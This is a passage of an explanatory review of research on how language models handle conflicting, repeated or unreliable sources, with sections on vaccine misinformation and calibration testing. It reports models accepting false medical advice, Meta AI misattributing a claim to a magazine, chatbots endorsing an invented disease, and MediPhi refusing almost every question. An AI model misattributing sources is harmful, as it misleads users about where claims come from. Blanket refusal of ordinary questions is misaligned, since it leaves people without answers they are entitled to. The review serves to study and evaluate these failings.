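Suppose one table lists an invented woman as married (answer A) and the other lists her as widowed (answer B). With no sources named, a model gives A a probability of 0.44 and B 0.36, and the remaining 0.20 goes to other words. Schuster and colleagues count only the two answers, so P(A | *C*) is 0.44 divided by 0.80, or 0.55. They then attribute the first table to the civil registry and the second to @GrantedMortal7505, and the model's probability for A rises to 0.70. The source preference is 0.70 − 0.55 = 0.15, or 15 percentage points in favour of the registry. (These probabilities are invented.)

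The subtraction matters because the model was already more likely to answer "married" before seeing any source information. The woman's age might make that answer more likely, or the model might favour whichever table comes first, as many models do. Schuster and colleagues also ran every question with the tables in the opposite order and averaged the results over all the pairs.

### Which sources the models favoured

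All 13 models favoured information with a source over information labelled as having no source. When both tables had sources, government ranked highest overall, followed by newspapers and then individuals, with named people and social media accounts ranked about the same. Eleven of the 13 models favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. Every model's preferences were also consistent, so a model that favoured government over newspapers and newspapers over individuals also favoured government over individuals.

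The models also tended to side with the newspaper with the larger circulation and the account with more followers. Personal details had weak effects, with most models favouring women, older people and people with academic titles. In the studies of human readers that Schuster and colleagues cite, however, people gave men more credibility.

The source named on a document can change a model's answer even when the content gives no reason to prefer either version, and models mostly favour the more credible source. The effect can be small, though. Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, favoured government information over unsourced information by 29.6 points, but over social media information by only 3.4.

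The value of a general preference for government sources also depends on how reliable the particular government is. Schuster and colleagues point out that outside interests can capture an institution, and they decline to say which ranking models should have. The ranking they found would favour a CDC page both before and after the agency changed its position on autism.

### When a weak source repeats itself

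Schuster and colleagues then gave the weaker side more support. They set a government agency against social media in three ways and measured how much the extra support shifted the models' preferences.

| How the social media claim appeared | Accounts behind it | Copies of the table | Average shift, in points | Side the models favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own table | 2 | 2 | 33.9 | Social media |
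| Two accounts named above one table | 2 | 1 | 6.2 | Government |
| One account, with its table printed twice | 1 | 2 | 30.0 | Social media |

The second and third rows show that the models responded to the number of copies and largely ignored the number of sources. A second account that agrees is at least a little extra evidence, since it may have got the information independently, but it hardly changed the models' answers when the table appeared only once. Printing one account's table twice adds no evidence, yet it made every model stop favouring the government agency.

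This is the repetition bias that Scholten and colleagues predicted on theoretical grounds. It resembles the illusory truth effect in people, but people usually see the repeated claim at different times and may have forgotten where they first saw it. The models had both copies in their context, under the same username, so they did not have to remember the source.

Credibility still had some influence, since repetition affected the models' answers most when neither claim had a source. But the models usually chose a repeated claim with no source over a claim stated once with a named source.

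The parent's search about the vaccine might return one official page and six sites that have copied the same rumour. A developer could remove exact duplicates before the model sees them, and Schuster and colleagues admit that this would have worked in their experiment. Removing copies is harder on the real web because sites reword what they copy, and software that deletes similar pages might also delete independent confirmation.

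### Instructions help a little, and training helps more

One simple remedy is to tell the model to consider credibility. Schuster and colleagues added an instruction to identify and assess the sources behind each answer. It ended, "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." This moved the models back towards preferring the government agency, but in most cases not far enough to restore their original ranking.

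Training worked better. The researchers made two copies of Gemma 3 4B and froze one, the "teacher". They gave the teacher a pair of conflicting tables without repetition and recorded its probabilities for A and B. The other copy, the "student", received the same pair, sometimes with one table repeated, and the training adjusted it to match the teacher's probabilities either way. The quantity that training made as small as possible was:

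*L* = 0.2 × *D*(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 × *D*(teacher, student with repetition)

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The first term keeps the student's ordinary behaviour close to the original. The second term has four times the weight and penalises the student for changing its answer when a table appears twice.

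The training examples used only newspapers and private individuals, but the student also improved on government and social media sources. When a claim from a government source conflicted with an unsourced claim, training combined with an instruction to consider credibility cut the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55. The student kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. When the opposing claim came from social media, the effect of repetition fell by 78.3%.

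This is a good result for a small amount of training, and it supports Scholten and colleagues' hope that engineers can correct the problem. But it comes from one small model reading tidy tables. The method also preserves the model's original ranking of sources, so a model that already favoured a bad source would favour it more consistently after training.

### Ratings that don't match behaviour

Studies in which models rate news outlets assume that a model's rating of an outlet is related to how it will use that outlet. Schuster and colleagues checked this by asking models directly which of two sources was more credible, for example an invented newspaper or a man called Matthew Chen. They then compared the answers with the preferences the same models had shown when resolving conflicts. They made 195 comparisons, covering 15 contrasts between kinds of source for each of 13 models.

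In 139 of these, the model's stated preference was in the same direction as its actual one, but stronger. In 38, or about one in five, the model significantly favoured one kind of source when asked which was more credible and the opposite kind when answering. For instance, only Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B favoured younger people over older ones when their claims conflicted, but both favoured older people when asked who was more credible.

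The models also agreed with one another more when asked whom to believe than when answering questions (0.77 versus 0.59, where 1 means identical rankings). This is likely because models learn the conventional opinion about who deserves belief from much the same text and repeat it when asked. Many of the 38 reversals involved personal details, where the models' actual preferences were weak, so those reversals matter less. Still, a model whose ratings closely match those of experts could use the same sources fairly erratically.

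*What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) found a larger gap in newer models between identifying the more reliable source and using that information to answer. Given two sources with different track records, three Qwen models with 27 billion parameters identified the more reliable one about 99% to 100% of the time. Yet swapping the track records changed their final choices by 0 to 4 percentage points. Misidentified sources do not explain the small effect in one of the three, Qwen3.5-27B, where excluding those cases changed it only from 0.67 to 0.68 points.

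In the terms used earlier, these models have good monitoring of their sources but almost no control. Other models in the study recognised the better source about as often but were influenced by it much more, so the gap isn't inherent in language models. Measuring one ability is therefore not enough to infer the other.

### Declining to choose

When two equally plausible tables conflict and neither has a source, the right response is to say that the question can't be answered. Schuster and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with this response as a third option. Eight of the 13 models gave it an average probability of less than 10%, including the three OLMo models, which gave it 1% or less. Only Qwen2.5 32B gave it more than 50%, at 59.4%.

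Naming the sources made little difference to most models. For Qwen2.5 32B the figure dropped to 45.8%, while for the smaller Qwen2.5 14B it rose from 46.2% to 55.9%. The right response is less obvious here, since a civil registry is a fair reason to favour one answer on whether someone is married. The failure is clearest without sources, where most models favoured an answer with no basis for it.

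These results are limited because the models date from 2024 and early 2025 and are far behind the best systems of late 2026. The models also couldn't reason step by step. Doing so might have let some of them notice that both copies of a table came from one account. They had to choose between A and B, whereas a model writing a paragraph can report both versions and say who supports each.

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) tested written answers from somewhat newer models in *ConflictScore*. They gave GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3 32B 100 contentious questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design, along with web pages that disagreed. They split each answer into separate claims and compared every claim with every page. A claim counted as conflicted if some pages supported it and others contradicted it. A claim that acknowledged both sides did not count as conflicted,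 because a page that supported only part of a claim still counted as supporting it.

Between 50% and 56% of the claims were conflicted, depending on the model and the instructions. Asking for balanced answers lowered the figure by at most two percentage points, and the most insistent request for balance raised it for Qwen3. So writing freely doesn't by itself make models acknowledge disagreement. But the score treats all pages equally. A model that correctly dismissed a hoax site would lose marks for not presenting the hoax as one side of the argument, so the score tests whether models notice conflict, not whether they resolve it well.

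### False advice in a hospital note

Medical claims concern real facts, so a model could in principle reject a false one whoever makes it. Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested whether models do this in a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. According to *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a press release from Mount Sinai, the New York health system where they work, the researchers used three kinds of material: real hospital discharge summaries with one false recommendation inserted into each, common health myths from Reddit, and 300 short clinical scenarios written by doctors. One altered summary told patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk to soothe their symptoms, and several models accepted this as ordinary medical guidance.

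Overall, the models accepted false information in roughly 32% of cases, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). The rate depended heavily on where the information appeared. Dennstädt, in *Medical False Statements*, gives figures of 46.1% for hospital notes and 8.9% for Reddit posts. (Both news reports say that the study covered 20 models, while the press release says nine.)

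Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, concluded that a claim's wording influences these models more than its accuracy does. The comparison between hospital notes and Reddit posts doesn't quite establish that, because they contained different falsehoods. A myth that circulates on Reddit has usually attracted many rebuttals, which may have been in the models' training data. The researchers made up the false recommendations in the hospital notes and placed each one among genuine advice about a real patient. To isolate the effect of the format, they would need to put the cold milk advice in a Reddit post and a Reddit myth in a discharge summary.

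A model that trusts a hospital note more than a Reddit post is also a better judge of sources than one that accepts both equally often. But the models seem to have relied on a source's respectability instead of checking the advice itself. A reader would make the same mistake by accepting the CDC's new wording on autism because of the agency's name.

Another part of the study gives clearer evidence because Omar and colleagues varied the argument attached to a false claim, using ten kinds of faulty reasoning. Most of these made the models less likely to accept the claim. Adding that many people supported it cut acceptance by almost 20 percentage points on average. The only two kinds that raised acceptance were an endorsement from a senior clinician and a warning that ignoring the claim could have serious consequences.

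The result for popularity seems odd given Schuster and colleagues' finding that repetition overrides credibility. Perhaps models have learned to distrust "many people believe this" as a familiar sign of a bad argument, while extra copies of a claim carry no such warning. This is only a guess, because the two studies used different tasks and mostly different models.

The models differed widely in how often they accepted the false claims. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, accepted 10.6% of them, while Gemma 3 4B and some others accepted more than 60%. Models with special medical training were not reliably better. One such model, MediPhi, accepted none, but only because it refused to answer almost everything. Even the best model named in these reports is now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current chatbots. It would still be worth testing again whether a senior clinician's endorsement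 makes models more likely to accept a false claim.

### An invented disease

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by computer screens. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes how they spread it through two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted online before peer review). The preprints' lead author had a name that translates roughly as "lying loser". The preprints acknowledged a colleague at the Starship Enterprise and funding from the "Galactic Triad", and at least one stated that the paper was entirely made up.

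In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini said that too much blue light caused it. Some chatbots brought it up when users described discoloured eyelids without naming it. Developers could hardly have trained new models on the material within weeks, so Copilot and Gemini probably found it by searching the web.

Schuster and colleagues' experiment tested conflicts between sources, but the bixonimania hoax involved none, because nobody else had written about the disease. A model that only compares documents would find nothing wrong. To detect the hoax, a model had to notice the jokes in the papers or doubt the disease because no medical textbook mentioned it. A person who read laterally, by checking other sources, would probably have noticed that absence and doubted the disease without opening the papers.

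Some scientists cited the fake preprints, apparently without reading them, and one journal had to retract a paper that did so. The comparison between people and chatbots is therefore less one-sided than the story suggests. Memorable answers from 2024 also don't show how often chatbots made the mistake. Several chatbots gave corrected answers after *Nature* reported on the hoax in April 2026.

### Whether citations support the answer

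A chatbot can name a good source without having relied on it. *When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026) distinguishes whether a cited source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's purpose. A working link to the CDC shows only that the source exists.

In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) built SourceCheckup, a tool for the second question. It generates typical medical questions, collects a model's answers and references, splits each answer into statements, and uses a language model to check each statement against the sources given. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that in an earlier version the checking model's verdicts matched the consensus of doctors more often than the doctors agreed with each other.

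The 2025 study covered seven models, 800 questions and about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, the sources didn't fully support between 50% and 90% of the answers, and sometimes contradicted them. Even with web search, about 30% of GPT-4o's individual statements lacked support, and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported.

Those last two figures imply that the unsupported statements were concentrated in certain answers. If every statement had an independent 30% chance of lacking support, an answer with five statements would be fully supported only 17% of the time (0.7⁵), but slightly more than half the answers were fully supported. A parent who finds one claim that its link doesn't support therefore has reason to check the rest of that answer more carefully.

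An unsupported statement may still be true, since the model may have learned it in training and attached an unsuitable link. But if what it learned is out of date, the parent can't tell from seeing that the link leads to a respectable site.

More recent systems may do better. A Washington University in St. Louis paper, cited by NPR, found that about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, lacked support in the sources they cited. Only a small fraction of those cases involved fabrication. The two studies used different questions and methods, so the drop from 30% to 11% doesn't measure progress.

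### Chatbots that search the web

In July 2026, NPR ran an experiment with NewsGuard to test how popular chatbots deal with bad sources in practice. The researchers chose 15 false stories that China, Iran, Russia or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story they wrote a neutral question, asking whether the event had happened, and a leading one that assumed it had. One leading question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, when in fact Russia had shelled it. They put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access, and to the search engines Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex.

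NPR checked whether each chatbot answer opened with a correct reply or a direct challenge to the premise, accurately analysed the premise or the sourcing at any point, and reached the right conclusion. It classed an answer as a debunk if it met all three criteria, a complete fail if it met none, and "muddled" otherwise. The score depends partly on where a correction appears, which matters because many readers stop early. When asked about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France, Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The answer mentioned a lack of official confirmation only in its sixth paragraph, and NPR didn't count it as a debunk.

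On average, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. All six corrected the question about the monastery. To compare them with search engines, NPR counted only the worst failures, in which an answer doesn't challenge the story at all. A search engine failed only if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood. This standard was generous to the search engines, since a user might never click on the one good link, but they still failed more often than the chatbots.

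Google's AI summaries above search results debunked most of the stories, Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half the questions, so its result is based on few answers. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context.

The AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites at about the same rate as the search engines listed them, so avoiding propaganda altogether evidently isn't why the chatbots did better. At least some of the time, they used information about who was making a claim. When the researchers asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT replied that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data. Its judgement of the source affected its answer, an effect the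 three Qwen models failed to show.

This contrasts with NewsGuard's own findings a year earlier. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), the rate at which chatbots spread false information had doubled since August 2024. Over that year, companies had given them web access and made them less likely to decline questions. NewsGuard's regular tests and the NPR experiment used different questions, so comparing them doesn't prove that chatbots have improved, but the difference makes it hard to still cite the 2025 figures as current.

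Bad sources may still make answers worse. Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sites more often than its successful ones did. The sites might have misled the model, or a shortage of other sources on some questions might explain both the failures and the citations. Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools are wrong more often when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. NewsGuard had already checked every story in the experiment, and a chatbot may do much worse on a rumour that nobody has investigated yet.

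Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, recommends asking a chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again after its first answer, and says the second answer is usually better. This is one expert's experience, not a measured result. His advice resembles the instruction that Schuster and colleagues gave their models, but a chatbot with web access can also look for new sources as well as reweigh the ones it has.

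All of NPR's questions were in English. NPR also reports on a study in *Nature* in which models described China's government and leaders more favourably when asked the same questions in Chinese rather than English. The researchers found a similar pattern for other countries with little media freedom, where state media can supply much of the text that models learn from.

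## What models do with vaccine misinformation

Unlike the false stories in NPR's experiment, which were only months old, the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism dates from the 1990s. Doctors and journalists have been rebutting it for most of the time since, so chatbots have far more material to draw on. In recent tests, models usually reject well-known vaccine myths but do worse on practical questions, such as how many doses someone needs and who shouldn't have a particular vaccine.

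### Multiple-choice tests

Siebielec and Raciborski (2026), in *Assessment of vaccine information accuracy across large language models*, tested four free chatbots in Polish between 24 and 27 March 2026. They took 90 multiple-choice questions from the vaccine website of Poland's National Institute of Public Health, ten on each of nine topics, and started a new chat for every question. Gemini 3 got 88 right (98%), DeepSeek-V3.2 got 87 (97%), Copilot got 83 (92%) and ChatGPT-5.3 got 77 (86%), compared with about 22 expected from guessing.

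Copilot also ran on a version of GPT-5.3, and its lead over ChatGPT was small enough to be due to chance. The gaps between ChatGPT and both Gemini and DeepSeek were harder to attribute to chance.

Some of the errors resembled popular myths. ChatGPT and Copilot both gave wrong answers about whether the mRNA in COVID-19 vaccines has long-term side effects and why children receive these vaccines. All four chatbots chose the wrong description of the chickenpox vaccine. They may share a factual error, or the answer key may have been wrong, since it dated from May 2025.

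The questions were also on a public website, so the models may have been trained on them or found them by searching. When Siebielec and Raciborski separately asked where to look for vaccine information, Gemini put that website first. Gemini's 98% score may partly reflect an ability to find the right page, which is useful to a parent but is different from being able to answer without it.

*Evaluating large language models on multilingual vaccine knowledge* (Chen, Wass and colleagues, 2026) introduced a much larger test, VaxEval, with 1,886 multiple-choice questions about 14 vaccines in English, Spanish and Chinese. Scores ranged from 77.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 90.3% for GPT-4o. Most of the 13 models tested came out between 2023 and early 2025, so these scores are largely out of date.

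Each model answered in three ways: directly, after seeing a few examples, and after an instruction to reason step by step. Overall, the instruction to reason lowered the odds of a correct answer by 21%. This looks like a warning against letting models think about vaccines, but the averages for each language suggest otherwise:

| | English | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering directly | 85.0% | 90.3% | 79.9% |
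| After a few examples | 86.9% | 90.2% | 81.8% |
| Reasoning step by step | 86.1% | 70.6% | 78.2% |

Nearly all of the fall was in Spanish, while reasoning helped slightly in English. It is hard to see why reasoning would damage a model's knowledge of vaccines by 20 points in one language. Something may have gone wrong in the Spanish runs, such as models giving their final answers in a form the scoring didn't recognise, though this is a guess.

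### The errors that remain

The models in VaxEval did best on questions about misconceptions, with 93.0% correct. They got only 82.5% right on dosing and recommendations, which made up about two-fifths of the test.

Chen and colleagues sorted 150 of the wrong answers by type. About half were overgeneralizations, in which a model applied a broad rule and left out a condition specific to the vaccine. Another third or so were errors about the interval between doses, the right age group, or contraindications (reasons a particular person shouldn't have a treatment). In one case, a model recommended two doses for people aged 15 or over, who needed three. In another, a model did not treat pregnancy as ruling out a live vaccine, which contains a weakened form of the germ.

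The MMR vaccine is also a live vaccine, so doctors don't give it to children with severely weakened immune systems. Telling parents that "the MMR vaccine is safe" is therefore good advice for most of them but dangerous for the few whose children have this condition. Scholten and colleagues predicted this kind of mistake.

A mistake such as a wrong interval between vaccine doses is harder to notice than a myth. A parent who reads that vaccines cause autism has probably heard that people dispute it, but a wrong interval looks as plausible as the right one and gives her no reason to check.

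### Eleven myths and a convinced believer

Models sometimes agree with users instead of correcting them, a tendency called sycophancy. Multiple-choice questions don't show whether models do this when a user already believes a vaccine myth. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions* (Reis, Bayer and colleagues, 2026) tested the free versions of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 for this in mid-2025. All five researchers work for Pfizer, which makes vaccines, but they took their 11 myths from a list by Germany's public health institute.

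Each model received two prompts about each myth. One came from a "curious skeptic", who asked whether the myth was true. The other came from a "convinced believer", who asserted that clear evidence and an expert consensus supported the myth and asked the model to compile that evidence. Two medical experts, who didn't know which model had written which answer, judged that all 66 answers refuted the myth.

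This result is encouraging because the believer never asked whether the myth was true, but it doesn't show that failures are negligible. Models that failed 3% of the time would still have about a 13% chance of answering 66 independent questions without a failure (0.97⁶⁶).

The answers to the believer were correct but harder to follow than the answers to the neutral question. The experts gave an average clarity rating of at least 4 out of 5 to 97% of the neutral answers, but to only 70% of the answers to the believer. On a standard readability scale, where lower scores mean harder text and 30 or less suits college graduates, GPT-5's score fell from 35.9 to 30.1 and Claude's from 27.2 to 21.0. Reis and colleagues didn't test whether the answers changed anyone's mind, and each conversation ended after one reply.

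In October 2026, testers from Ross's centre pushed ChatGPT to help them refuse the measles vaccine. When they asked what they could tell their doctor to support the decision, ChatGPT suggested bringing the child's medical history and offered to help prepare questions about autism, side effects or the number of vaccines. When they asked for a nearby doctor who would let them skip the vaccine, it found a practice in Philadelphia that accepts unvaccinated children, but added that this didn't mean the practice would sign exemptions.

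HealthDay (2026) reports less favourable results from a study in *BMJ Open*. In February 2025, researchers asked five chatbots questions prone to misinformation. Two experts rated 49.6% of the answers problematic, including 19.6% they rated highly problematic. But that figure combines vaccines with cancer, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, so it can't be compared with the results for vaccine myths alone. An answer can also refute a myth and still contain other problems.

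### Why refuting a myth isn't the same as judging a source

A model can pass most of these tests without judging any source. Its training text contains many pages explaining that vaccines don't cause autism, so "no" is a likely continuation of a question about whether they do.

Zeke Emanuel, a cancer specialist and bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, gives a similar explanation in an Associated Press story by Perrone (2026), *RFK Jr.'s embrace of AI confounds some MAHA allies and medical experts*. Kennedy had said that AI would free Americans from "medical tyranny" by letting them check their medical advice. Emanuel replied that AI "aggregates the information we have in the medical literature", so people get medical expertise from it. If he is right, a chatbot makes it convenient to consult the medical profession, but it can't independently check the profession's advice.

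Emanuel's account is incomplete, since models also learn from forums and campaign sites. Perrone reports that the health chatbots from OpenAI and Anthropic use models trained on peer-reviewed papers and professional guidelines, and that the companies incorporate feedback from doctors. If a model firmly denies that vaccines cause autism, that may therefore be partly because people judged the sources beforehand.

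A result from VaxEval fits the idea that models depend on existing rebuttals and explanations. The models averaged 90.5% on questions about the widely discussed influenza vaccine but 76.4% on questions about the dengue vaccine, though the latter may also have been harder.

Testing only myths has another problem. A model that rejected every alarming claim about vaccines would get a perfect score on Reis and colleagues' test, but vaccines do have some side effects, and parents need accurate information about them from a chatbot. The test therefore doesn't measure what Pfänder and Altay call discernment.

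To separate judgement from recall, researchers need cases where recall gives no answer or the wrong one, such as new claims. Suppose a little-known website reports that a batch of measles vaccine contains the wrong ingredient. Nobody has rebutted the story yet, and it could be true, because manufacturing faults happen. If a parent asks about it, a good answer would tell her that only one unfamiliar site has reported the fault, that no regulator seems to have confirmed it, and where she can check the batch number. A stock reply about vaccine safety would be a poor answer even if the story later turned out to be false, because it wouldn't address the reported fault.

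### Answers about a page that has changed

The other useful case is a trusted source that has become unreliable, such as the CDC's revised autism page. Models trained before November 2025 would have learned from the old version and from the many pages that cited it.

The CDC's current *Autism and Vaccines* page is hard to interpret even for a model that reads all of it, because the old heading still stands above text that contradicts it. Search software often gives a model extracts instead of whole pages. One chatbot might receive the heading and another the text below it, and they could cite the same page for opposite conclusions.

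In Ross's account of the October 2026 test, ChatGPT said that the best available evidence shows the measles vaccine doesn't cause autism. It also cited the CDC's advice to give the first dose at 12 to 15 months and the second at 4 to 6 years. So it relied on the CDC for the schedule but contradicted the agency's current page on autism, as a careful reader might well do.

But ChatGPT may have answered the autism question from what it learned in training, in which case it did not need to judge whether the revised page was reliable.

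Siebielec and Raciborski's question about where to find vaccine information has a similar limitation. All four chatbots named the World Health Organization. ChatGPT and Copilot also named the CDC, four months after it changed its position on vaccines and autism, while Gemini and DeepSeek named the CDC's European counterpart. The two reviewers accepted the CDC as a credible source, which is defensible for many vaccine questions. But they judged organisations rather than pages, so they would not have rated a model higher for distinguishing the CDC's good pages from its bad one.

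Paediatricians have had to make this distinction. Brown (2026) reports in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump's CDC on Vaccine Guidance* that many no longer feel able to recommend the CDC to parents as reliable, and that some are writing their own guidance.

Researchers could test models much as Böhm and colleagues tested people, by giving a model each version of the CDC statement and then asking about vaccine safety. They could also attribute the new statement to an unknown blog. If the model expressed more doubt about vaccines when the statement was attributed to the CDC than when it was attributed to the blog, the attribution would explain the difference. The test should include a question about the dose schedule, to catch models that ignore everything from the CDC.

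### A chatbot limited to official sources

Oberoi (2026) reports in *The US government now has an AI chatbot* that America.gov, the government's chatbot, draws on more than 29,000 official sources. This raises the question of what happens when one of those sources is wrong.

Gounder asked 37 questions for CBS News, on subjects including autism and vaccines, and got mixed results. CBS published them on 30 September 2026, the day after the launch. On launch day, Kennedy said that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". A chatbot that takes its health information from Kennedy's agencies can't give an independent opinion on what those agencies publish.

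In August 2026, President Trump claimed that the United States was requiring "72 jabs" for children. *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) reports that the chatbot, America.gov, contradicted him. It answered that there was no such requirement and that the CDC provides guidance for clinicians. It added that CDC materials described protecting children against 14 diseases before the age of two, and that combination vaccines reduce the number of injections.

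A rule of using only official documents makes a chatbot dependent on the accuracy of those documents, though it doesn't make the chatbot repeat whatever officials say. If an agency replaces a sound page with a misleading one, the chatbot can't check the new page against medical societies or foreign health agencies. It can only check it against other official pages, if any still give the older view.

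The people who run a chatbot can also change what it will answer. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that on 29 September the America.gov chatbot answered a question about the 2020 election by saying that federal assessments had not found enough fraud to change the result. The next day it declined to answer the same question. It was unclear whether the administration had altered the chatbot's settings. Legum reports that the chatbot answered a question about grocery prices in the morning and refused it in the afternoon. By the evening it was answering that question and similar ones again.

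Although these questions weren't about vaccines, they show why test results from one day may not describe the chatbot a week later. They also make abstention harder to interpret. A chatbot that declines to answer a parent may have detected a gap in its knowledge, or it may be following a rule about the topic. Only the first involves metacognition, and the parent can't tell from the refusal which one occurred.

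### Checking one claim, step by step

Suppose a parent reads on the CDC's website that studies have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism. She could investigate the claim herself or ask a chatbot with web search. A good investigation has much the same steps either way, but different things can go wrong.

1. **Notice the conflict.** She remembers that the CDC used to say the opposite, which makes her wonder what happened. The chatbot may have the old statement in its weights and the new one in its input, which is a knowledge conflict. It could mention this or silently follow one of them.

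2. **Find out why the page changed.** She searches for news about it. The Colorado broadcaster KRDO quotes Halladay, an autism expert, as saying that no CDC scientists vetted the new text and that it came from administrators at the health department. A chatbot could find the same report in seconds, but only if it searched for the change. A search for "do vaccines cause autism" might return nothing but medical pages.

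3. **Consult other bodies.** Halladay recommends groups such as the American Academy of Pediatrics, and says that European countries, the UK, Canada and Mexico all stand by the statement that vaccines don't cause autism. The chatbot has an advantage here, since it can read far more of these pages than a tired parent will.

4. **Weigh what they say.** National health agencies have their own experts, so their agreement adds evidence. Ten news stories quoting the CDC's new page add almost none. People often miss this difference, and so did the models in Schuster and colleagues' experiment.

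5. **Act on the result.** She might reject the statement about autism, keep using the CDC's measles schedule, and ask her paediatrician about anything else that has changed. The chatbot has to put its conclusion into an answer. "No, vaccines don't cause autism" is correct, but it won't prepare her for opening the CDC link and finding a page that disagrees. A better answer would explain that the agency changed its statement without new evidence, and that other medical bodies still reject the link.

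Few parents would do all of this. Liao and Sundar offered people a simple checking button, and most didn't press it. A chatbot that did steps two and three reliably could therefore help many parents, even if it was no better than a careful person at step four.

### Do chatbots make people believe vaccine myths?

KFF (2026) surveyed 2,480 American adults in May 2026 and found that people who often asked AI about health were more likely to believe the autism myth, even if chatbots usually reject it. Among those who used AI for health advice at least weekly, 35% considered it "probably" or "definitely" true that the MMR vaccine has been proven to cause autism, compared with 20% of those who never used it for this. Frequent users were also more likely to endorse myths about mRNA vaccines. The link between using AI and believing myths remained after KFF accounted for factors such as age, race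 and ethnicity, education and political party.

The survey questioned people at only one point in time, so it can't establish that chatbots caused the beliefs. The beliefs may have come first, since someone who already doubts what her doctor says about vaccines has a good reason to ask a chatbot instead.

Other factors could also lead people both to use chatbots and to believe myths. KFF found that 46% of adults without a health care provider they trust believed or leaned towards believing that COVID-19 vaccines had killed more people than the virus, compared with 24% of those with one. People without a trusted doctor may ask chatbots more because they have nobody better to ask. Of those who used social media for health information at least weekly, 37% believed or leaned towards believing the autism myth, compared with 16% of those who never did, and many people may use both social media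 and chatbots. KFF doesn't list trust in a provider or social media use among the factors it accounted for when comparing AI users with non-users.

Chatbots could still contribute to false beliefs about vaccines. They sometimes give wrong answers, and even a correct rebuttal repeats the myth, which might make it feel more familiar later. To find out whether chatbots have this effect, researchers would have to randomly assign people to use a chatbot or do something else, then compare their beliefs.

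How useful a chatbot appears depends a good deal on what it is compared with. University of Pennsylvania researchers studied a chatbot for parents hesitant about the HPV vaccine. In TechTarget's *As vaccine hesitancy grows, can AI chatbots provide public health info?*, one of those researchers, Guntuku, argues for testing AI tools "against realistic alternatives". His colleague Neil Sehgal doubts that all such parents would choose to spend three minutes reading a CDC page. A chatbot might do no better than three minutes with a good web page, but much better than the social media feed a parent would otherwise have read.

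## How calibration is tested in answers about health, and what the tests find

A chatbot is more useful to a parent asking about vaccines if its confidence helps her tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Researchers test this by asking a model many questions with agreed answers and comparing its confidence with how often it is right. Medicine suits such tests because its exams supply thousands of questions with answer keys. But an exam is very different from a worried parent's conversation with a chatbot, which limits what she can learn from the results.

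### A test from start to finish

In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model answered 2,000 questions from MedMCQA, a large collection of multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The researchers picked 100 questions at random from each of 20 specialties.

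After each model answered, the researchers used a second prompt to show it the question and its answer and ask for a confidence score from 0 ("definitely uncertain") to 100 ("definitely certain"). They divided the score by 100 and treated the result as the model's stated probability of being right.

The wording of such prompts matters. This one told the model to "rate the uncertainty" of the answer, although a high score meant certainty. A model that took those words literally would have given the lowest scores to the answers it was most sure of, though the results suggest that this was rare. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) instead asks the model for the probability that it could answer correctly without seeking more information. The model gives this figure without answering the question. It might reasonably expect to do well on a question and then produce an answer that deserves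 little confidence, so two tests of "confidence" may not measure the same thing.

### What the scores measure

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions about vaccines and gets 80 right, with these levels of confidence:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 54 | 90% | 5 points |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
| 60% | 10 | 5 | 50% | 10 points |

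The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It is the gap between accuracy and confidence in each confidence band, weighted by the band's share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵢ / *n*) × |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|

Here *n*ᵢ is the number of answers in band *i* and *n* is the total. For this chatbot, the ECE is 0.60 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.07. A perfect score would be zero. The formula uses the size of each gap but not its direction, so an underconfident model can have the same ECE as an overconfident one.

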